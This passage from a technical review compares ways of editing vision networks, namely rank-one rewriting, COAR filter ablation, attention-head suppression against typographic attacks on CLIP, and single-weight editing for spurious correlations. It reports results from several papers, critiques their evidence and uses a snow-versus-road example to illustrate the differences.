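| Same disease, different type of scan | Errors fixed | 15–41 | 5–22 |
| Same finding alongside others | Errors fixed | 28–63 | 13–31 |
| Other findings in the same image | Right answers kept | 18–50 | 18–55 |

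The first row is the usual test of generalisation, and both methods do well on it, but it would be too easy for a concept-level edit because the correct answer stays the same. The last two rows are more useful. An engineer could edit a classifier with snow alone, test it on streets with snow and fog, and then check whether it still recognises the other things in the picture. A classifier that outputs one label would need a substitute for the second check, such as its scores for the other objects. The counterpart to changing the scan would be showing snow at night or through an infrared camera, since it is still snow. The tests that reword the question don't apply to a classifier that receives only pictures.

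Another test in the benchmark edits the model on one scan, then tests it on a scan from the same patient's next visit. In one failure, the edit made a model correctly identify consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) on the first scan, but the model then also reported consolidation on a healthy scan taken three months later. The edit had tied the answer more to the patient's image than to the visible sign of disease. An equivalent test for the snow edit would use photographs of one street with and without snow, and the model should give a parked van the same label in both.

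The researchers traced part of the problem to representations that were too similar. In the models they measured, the vectors for different images and questions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. When they edited only questions about the brain and lungs, LoRA also shifted the representations of the abdomen and heart. Rank-one rewriting uses the key statistics matrix to correct for shared directions, but LoRA has no such correction.

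*One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026) suggests another useful check, which is to keep the scene but change the visual evidence so that the correct answer changes. The edited model's prediction should change with it. For the volleyball edit, one could replace the ball with a basketball and leave the players and the court alone. A classifier that had merely learned to favor the label "volleyball" would fail. After a snow edit, one could keep the snowy street and swap the van for a bus or a real snowplow.

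Correcting an answer and rewriting a rule therefore need different instructions as well as different tests. The right answer for one picture doesn't identify which part of the picture misled the model. In *ReasonEdit*, the user can supply that information as a list of facts that lead to the answer, each linked to a region of the image. Its tests include new questions that depend on the same reasoning. This is the closest that editing of vision-language models has come to specifying a rule. However, the method stores the facts outside the model and adds them to later questions as text. The weights do not change, so the image network still responds to snow as it did before.

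## Could switching off parts of the network, or changing a single weight, do the same job?

A rewrite gives a layer a new output for snow. An engineer could instead switch off the parts of the network through which snow causes the error, or change the single weight that contributes most to it. Neither requires deciding what the network should treat snow as.

### Finding the parts to switch off

*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) introduces COAR, a method for estimating how much each part of a network contributes to a prediction. In a ResNet-50, the parts are its 22,720 convolutional filters, each of which computes one entry of a layer's output vectors. In a ViT-B/16, they are 82,944 rows of weight matrices. Switching a part off means setting its weights to zero.

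COAR measures a prediction by its margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. A positive margin means the prediction is right. For one image and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the steps are:

1. Switch off a random 5% of the filters and record the image's margin.
2. Repeat this 100,000 times with different random sets.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the margin from the filters left on: margin ≈ b + Σ wᵢ.

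The number wᵢ is filter i's estimated contribution. If it is negative, the filter lowers the margin, and switching it off should help.

A simpler method is to switch off one filter at a time and add up the effects. When the researchers switched off new random sets of 5% of the filters, these sums had a correlation of 0.34 with the true margins, compared with 0.65 for COAR. The linear model is still only a rough guide, because filters interact.

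To make an edit, the engineer supplies target images, which the network handles badly, and reference images. Each filter then gets a score:

τᵢ = (mean of wᵢ over targets − mean of wᵢ over references) / (standard error of the difference)

The edit switches off the k filters with the most negative scores. In one case, the network had labelled a photograph of a ballpoint pen "keyboard", and switching off three filters corrected the label. The researchers could correct every misclassified ImageNet test image this way, with a separate edit for each. The median loss in overall accuracy was at most 0.2%.

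For a concept such as snow, adding a class to the references can make the edit more likely to harm that class. Suppose the targets are scooters on snow and the engineer adds skis to the references to protect them. A filter that detects snow lowers the margin for the scooters and raises it for the skis. Both effects lower the filter's score, so the edit becomes more likely to switch the filter off. The engineer would find the damage only by checking accuracy on skis.

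### What the edits repaired

The table shows accuracy, in percent, on the images that each edit was meant to help.

| Problem | Network | Parts switched off | Before | After | Effect on other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | ResNet-50 | 210 | 64 | 83 | No loss of average accuracy |
| CelebA, worst group | ResNet-50 | 26 | 47 | 85 | Test accuracy down 5% |
| Blue square planted in CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 25 | 37 | 84 | Loss of at most 1% |
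| Synthetic words on objects | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 300 | 51 | 89 | No loss without words |
| Real words on objects | CLIP ViT-B/16 | the same 300 | 54 | 86 | No loss without words |

CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits, and the task is to recognise blond hair. Few of the blond people in the training images are men, so the network does worst on blond men. The edit raised accuracy on blond men but lowered overall accuracy. Average accuracy across the groups, with each group counted equally, rose from 84% to 90%.

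These edits needed few images. For the bird and hair tasks, the paper's main text gives 20 training images from each group, but its appendix gives ten targets and ten references for the birds and 20 of each for the hair task. For the task involving words, the main text gives 15 pairs of images with and without text, and the appendix gives 25. However, the researchers chose how many filters to switch off by tracking worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires images labelled by group.

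The result on real words is the most persuasive, because the edit used only computer-drawn text and still worked on photographs of real notes. The drawn and real attacks shared words such as "taxi" and "twitter", so the test is weaker evidence that the edit would work on new words.

The researchers say that switching parts off is probably not the best way to edit a network. They did it mainly to test whether COAR's estimates were useful.

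### Attention heads that read

Later work on written words switches off larger parts of the network. An attention layer in a transformer consists of several heads, each of which gathers information from other positions in its own way. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that attend to text. They placed words at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured what share of each head's attention to the image went to that strip. Starting with the heads that had the highest share, they stopped each one from writing to the class token if this improved accuracy on images with misleading text. They ended the search before accuracy on ordinary images fell by one percentage point.

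In the smallest of five CLIP models, accuracy on a set of 180 photographs with real notes rose from 53.9% to 85.0%. COAR produced a similar rise, from 54% to 86%, on photographs from the same set. These results don't show that the methods work equally well, because the CLIP models had different training data and COAR's figure is an average over four words on held-out images.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, find the reading heads without class labels. They break each head's output into simpler features and look for those that respond most strongly to images with little in common except text. Their best defence raised accuracy on the photographs with notes from 45.6% to 82.4%, averaged over five models. On the same data, *Dyslexify* reached 63.7% and Defense-Prefix, which adds a learned token to CLIP's text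 input, reached 67.8%. Their best defence lowered accuracy on ordinary images by one point, compared with 0.3 for *Dyslexify* and 0.1 for Defense-Prefix.

Liu and colleagues also tried suppressing a head only when its output was unusually large for an image without text. This reduced the accuracy loss on ordinary images to 0.2 points, but accuracy on the photographs with notes fell to 76.8%. An engineer could use the same method to leave a snow-sensitive part of the network alone in most pictures, but it would not distinguish skis from scooters.

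### Resetting one weight

Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, change much less of the network. They treat a shortcut as a hidden class that the network can already recognise, although it has no label for it. In Waterbirds, for example, the hidden classes are land and water backgrounds. Their method has four steps:

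1. Copy the network and give the copy a new final layer that predicts the background.
2. Train only that layer, on images labelled by background.
3. Score every connection in the layer and pick the one most important for recognising the shortcut.
4. Change the weight of the corresponding connection in the original network.

For a connection e and a class c, let A_c be the total activation on the connection over all images of the class, and G_c the total size of the loss gradient with respect to its weight. The score is

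S_c(e) = (H(G) / H(A)) · G_c · A_c

H is entropy, which is high when the totals are spread evenly over the classes and low when a few classes dominate. A connection therefore scores well if it is active and sensitive for class c, few classes activate it, and many classes have large gradients there.

#### Does the theorem justify the score?

The ratio of entropies comes from a two-part theorem. The first part is that a connection active for fewer classes is better at telling classes apart. The proof of this part assumes that, when a connection is active, all the classes that activate it are equally likely, so n classes leave an uncertainty of log n.

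Without that assumption, the conclusion can fail. Suppose one connection is active equally often for two classes, which leaves one bit of uncertainty about the class. Another is active for four classes, but 97% of the time for one of them and 1% for each of the others, which leaves 0.24 bits. The connection that is active for more classes is then more informative. This is a bigger problem for the theorem than for the score, because H(A) uses the actual totals, not just the number of classes.

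The second part is the claim that a connection with large gradients for more classes contributes more, because n classes form n(n − 1)/2 pairs to tell apart. This is harder to defend, because each weight in the final layer feeds only one class's score. Changing a weight that feeds "snowmobile" cannot affect how "school bus" compares with "fire truck", even if the gradient is large for images of both. Under the proof, they would still count as a pair that the weight separates.

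Hakemi and colleagues trained a network to sort handwritten digits into odd and even, then tried to make it forget one digit at a time. The full score removed digits more completely than activations and gradients alone, and did slightly less damage to the other digits. It failed on the digit 3, perhaps because a 3 shares most of its features with an 8.

#### The replacement weight

The new weight is not zero. If **w** contains all the weights that feed a class's score and wⱼ is the one to change, the replacement is

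wⱼ′ = −(‖**w**‖² − wⱼ² + 1) / wⱼ

This makes the plane that represents the class's score perpendicular to its original position. Hakemi and colleagues describe this as cancelling the connection's effect, but that would require a weight of zero. Their formula instead reverses the weight's sign and often makes it much larger in magnitude. If ‖**w**‖² is 1 and wⱼ is 0.1, the new weight is −19.9, so a feature that was weak evidence for the class becomes very strong evidence against it.

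For shortcuts, they therefore move the weight only a fraction r of the way to its replacement. In this example, the weight reaches zero at r = 0.5% and −0.3 at r = 2%. They increase r until average accuracy falls substantially or a different group has the lowest accuracy. Hakemi and colleagues list the method as needing no group labels, but choosing r this way requires knowing each group's accuracy.

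Training the copy also takes data, with 749 images used for MetaShift, a test with cats and dogs in unfamiliar settings, and 16,788 for Waterbirds. CelebA used 202,599, the size of the whole collection, so the training images seem to include the test images, although labelled by gender rather than hair colour.

#### Worst-group and average accuracy

The table compares the ResNet-50 edit with methods that retrain all or part of a network. Accuracies are in percent, and each average is the worst-group accuracy plus the reported gap.

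| Method | Waterbirds worst | Waterbirds average | CelebA worst | CelebA average | MetaShift worst | MetaShift average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3 | 99.7 | 48.8 | 95.9 | 62.1 | 72.9 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 93.5 | 88.9 | 92.9 | 66.0 | 73.6 |
| PDE | 90.3 | 92.4 | 91.0 | 92.0 | – | – |
| DFR | 92.9 | 94.2 | 88.3 | 91.3 | 72.8 | 77.5 |
| DaC | 92.3 | 95.3 | 81.9 | 91.4 | 78.3 | 79.3 |
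| DFR+ExMap | 92.5 | 96.0 | 84.4 | 91.8 | – | – |
| One weight | 93.2 | 95.1 | 84.9 | 90.3 | 78.3 | 78.4 |

The gains are large for such a small change, but the lead over DFR on Waterbirds is only 0.3 points, about the size of the reported variation. On CelebA, the edit did worse than several other methods, and average accuracy fell by 5.6 points. Hakemi and colleagues suggest that the network's features for gender and hair colour are more entangled than its features for birds and backgrounds.

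A ViT-B/16 started with higher worst-group accuracy, which rose from 89.3% to 93.6% on Waterbirds and from 94.1% to 95.4% on CelebA. Its average accuracy fell by 0.6 points on Waterbirds and 0.3 points on CelebA.

### Redirecting snow or removing its influence

The snow-to-road edit is meant to remove the evidence that snow provides for "snowmobile" and add the evidence that a road provides for "motor scooter". Switching off a snow filter can directly do only the first. Kim and Do also removed snow's influence without replacing it with that of a road.

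An invented example shows when the difference matters. Suppose snow adds three points to the "snowmobile" score and a road adds two points to the "motor scooter" score. The table gives the "motor scooter" score minus the "snowmobile" score, so a positive number means the network chooses "motor scooter".

| Picture | Unedited | Snow removed | Snow treated as road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scooter in plain view, on snow | −2 | +1 | +3 |
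| Half-hidden scooter, on snow | −4 | −1 | +1 |
| Real snowmobile, on snow | −4.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 |

Removing the influence of snow and redirecting snow to road both correct the first picture, but only redirection corrects the second, where the visible parts of the scooter aren't enough to identify it without evidence from the context. Redirection also makes the network label the real snowmobile a scooter, because it supplies evidence of a road that isn't there. An engineer whose cameras record only city streets might accept that error, but one working at a ski resort would do better to remove the influence of snow.

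Rewriting can do either job, since the engineer chooses the new value. The edit that made CLIP treat "iPod" as blank paper was a removal in this sense. The single-weight edit can do more than remove, because it can turn a feature into evidence against a class. It also leaves most classes' scores unchanged, as do the language-model agents' edits to the final layer.

The three methods also ask for different things from the user:

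| | Rewriting | COAR | Single weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| User supplies | An exemplar and images for the key statistics; no class labels for the edit itself | Labelled target and reference images; group labels to choose how many parts to switch off | Images labelled for the shortcut; accuracy by group to choose r |
| What changes | One direction in one layer | Whole filters or rows, in any layer | One final-layer weight per class |
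| What happens to the concept | It takes on another concept's value | It loses influence | It loses influence or counts against the class |

Switching off a filter is less selective than a rank-one update. It removes the filter's response to every image, and some filters in the ResNet-50 responded strongly to images with no obvious common theme. A rank-one update barely changes the layer's response to a key that has little overlap with the snow key after whitening.

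### Which methods have faced the same test?

Yang and colleagues ran the closest comparison between rewriting and switching parts off. In their tests with varied triggers, they gave a neuron-pruning method the same single image as the edit. After pruning, the attack still succeeded on 27% to 37% of images across four levels of trigger visibility and on 29% to 35% across four trigger positions, compared with less than 10% after editing. Pruning also left overall accuracy about 1.6 points lower. These results favour editing over that pruning method, but the test did not include COAR, which chooses what to switch off in a different way.

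No published study compares any two of rewriting, COAR and single-weight editing on the same networks and images. COAR and single-weight editing both have results for a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, but they started from different networks. Worst-group accuracy before editing was 64% for the network used with COAR and 75.3% for the one used with single-weight editing, so the final accuracies can't be used to rank the methods.

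Waterbirds would be an incomplete test anyway, because the goal there is to make the background matter less. The 2021 photographs of vehicles on snow would suit a comparison better if someone added pictures of half-hidden vehicles and real snowmobiles. On those pictures, making the network treat snow as road should give different predictions from removing snow's influence.
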